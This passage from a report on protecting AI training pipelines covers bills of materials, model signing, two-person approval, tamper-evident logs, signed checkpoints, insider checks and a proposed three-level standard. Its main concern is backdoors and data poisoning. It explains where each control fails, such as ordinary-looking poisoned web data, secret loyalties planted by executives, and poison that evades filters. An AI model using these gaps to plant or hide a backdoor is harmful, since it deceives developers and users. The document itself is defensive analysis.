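The tool checks whether a field has content, but nobody routinely checks whether the content is true. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) likewise notes that any bill of materials can have every required field and still contain wrong values. An attacker who uploads an altered copy of a popular model can also copy its documentation, and would probably get the same score as the original. Many of the 269 models with the top score were compressed or redistributed versions of well-known models. There is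 no sign that anything was wrong with them, but a top score does not rule out a problem.

Some newer tools create the bill of materials while the model is training. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which records hashes of the datasets and details of the computing environment, then signs the record. This makes it much harder to hide the use of a dataset afterwards. It does not protect against poisoned data that nobody has recognised, and someone who controls the training computers might still be able to feed the tool false information.

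The most common obstacle may simply be that companies give documentation a low priority. An engineer at a small logistics company told Rajbahadur and colleagues that start-ups usually do this and then spend a lot of time explaining their systems. A tool that fills in the bill of materials automatically is more likely to help such a company than a longer list of required fields.

### Controls on the training pipeline

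Checking a signature doesn't show outsiders who changed the training data or replaced a saved model inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne recommend several controls on such changes.

Requiring two people to approve important changes prevents one employee, or an intruder with one stolen account, from making them alone. Banerjee and Aarne would require this for changes to datasets and data filters and for the release of a new model. The second person needs enough time and knowledge to examine the change, but even a careful reviewer may miss well-made poisoned data. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, a language model that had been given an exact description of the attack still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. Two-person approval is therefore better at stopping unauthorised changes than at finding harmful data in an authorised one.

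A tamper-evident log records who did what and makes later changes to the record visible. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If an insider edits entry 500, its new hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The insider could hide the edit by recalculating the hashes in every later entry, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the insider's control, or use storage that doesn't allow rewriting. The log still won't show events that nobody recorded.

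Model signing can also cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. If an attacker replaces a checkpoint, its hash will not match the signed hash when training resumes. After release, the company can also compare the model serving customers with the version it approved.

Verifying what happens between two checkpoints is much harder, because training constantly changes the weights and there is no correct hash to compare them with. Saving every step would be very expensive. For a model with 5 trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, one copy of the weights takes up 10 terabytes. Copies from 100,000 training steps would take up a million terabytes, not counting the data and settings for each step. An auditor could instead start from one checkpoint, repeat the training with the recorded data and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. But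 training runs are not normally exactly repeatable, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into making them repeatable.

Checks on insiders include screening people before they get access to sensitive systems, limiting access to what their work requires and watching for unusual activity. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing knowledge of the data filters among several teams so that no one can easily design poison to pass all of them. They concede that this could make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole system. To test whether someone has sabotaged a filter, a company can add known malicious samples and see whether the filter catches them.

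Executives can often override these rules, so a company could automatically report every override to the board or an outside auditor. An executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model would then have to explain the override or find accomplices.

All these controls slow down work, and Banerjee and Aarne think this discourages companies from adopting them. There appear to be no public figures on how many frontier developers use them to protect training, as opposed to preventing the theft of finished models.

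### Three proposed levels of protection

Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write a voluntary standard with three levels of integrity protection, designed to withstand increasingly strong attackers. They adapted the levels from a RAND report on preventing the theft of model weights.

| Level | Attacker | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
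| 2 | Ordinary operations by many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100, for roughly a year | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000, over several years | Up to about $1 billion |

NIST would start with the first level, because the higher ones need further research. The standard would cover data provenance, model versions, access controls, insider monitoring and ways to prove to users which model they are using. Government departments could then ask for a particular level when they buy AI systems.

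The levels are useful for discussing how much protection is enough, but they describe attackers and do not yet specify the controls required at each level, so a company couldn't demonstrate today that it had reached level 1.

An attacker's budget is also a better guide to whether they can carry out some attacks than others. Breaking into a well-defended company and replacing its weights takes skilled people and money, but an attacker far below level 1 could try publishing 250 poisoned web pages, although good filters would make this attack harder. A disgruntled engineer needs almost no budget because they already have access. NIST could set separate requirements for intruders, insiders and public data at each level.

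### Compliance without security

Critics of shared standards worry that companies will produce the documents a buyer requires and consider the problem solved. The bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face give some support to this worry. All of them had the required structure, so they would satisfy a buyer who asked only for a valid bill, but most would have been of little use to someone trying to trace a poisoned dataset.

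Completing forms for several customers can also take engineers away from testing models for backdoors. Customers who see a valid signature, a complete bill of materials and a security certificate may check the model less carefully.

Without a common standard, each company usually does something different or nothing at all. Customers then can't verify a model automatically, and a warning about a dataset has to go to every company that might have used it. The paperwork is worth having if it speeds up these checks and warnings, even though it can't show that a model is free of backdoors.

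Buyers could reduce the problem by asking suppliers for a demonstration. A bank might pick a random file from a dataset Elm says it used, and give Elm until the end of the next day to list every model trained on that file. The bank could also change one byte of a signed model and check whether its own software still loads it. A government customer could have testers try to add a harmless marked file to a developer's training data with only one person's approval. A supplier that had only filled in the forms would probably fail these tests, which cost little compared with retraining a model.

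These practices guard against backdoors at different points of entry. Poisoned web data that looks ordinary can get past all of them, and provenance records become useful only once someone finds the poison.

| Practice | Entry points it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model signing | Changes to released model files; imitations, if users know the genuine signer | Poisoned training data; a backdoor from a guilty publisher |
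| Data provenance records | Tracing poison from the web, suppliers and synthetic data | Poison that nobody has noticed; false entries |
| Bills of materials | Tracing products that use an affected dataset or base model | Missing or false entries; copies without a bill |
| Two-person approval | Changes by one insider or stolen account, including to private fine-tuning data | Poison that looks harmless; accomplices; executive overrides |
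| Tamper-evident logs | Investigating insiders and intruders | Unrecorded actions; the attack itself, which a log does not prevent |
| Signed checkpoints | Replacement of stored weights inside the company | Poisoned data; tampering between checkpoints |
| Checks on insiders | Recruited or disgruntled staff | Poison from outside; people who pass the checks |
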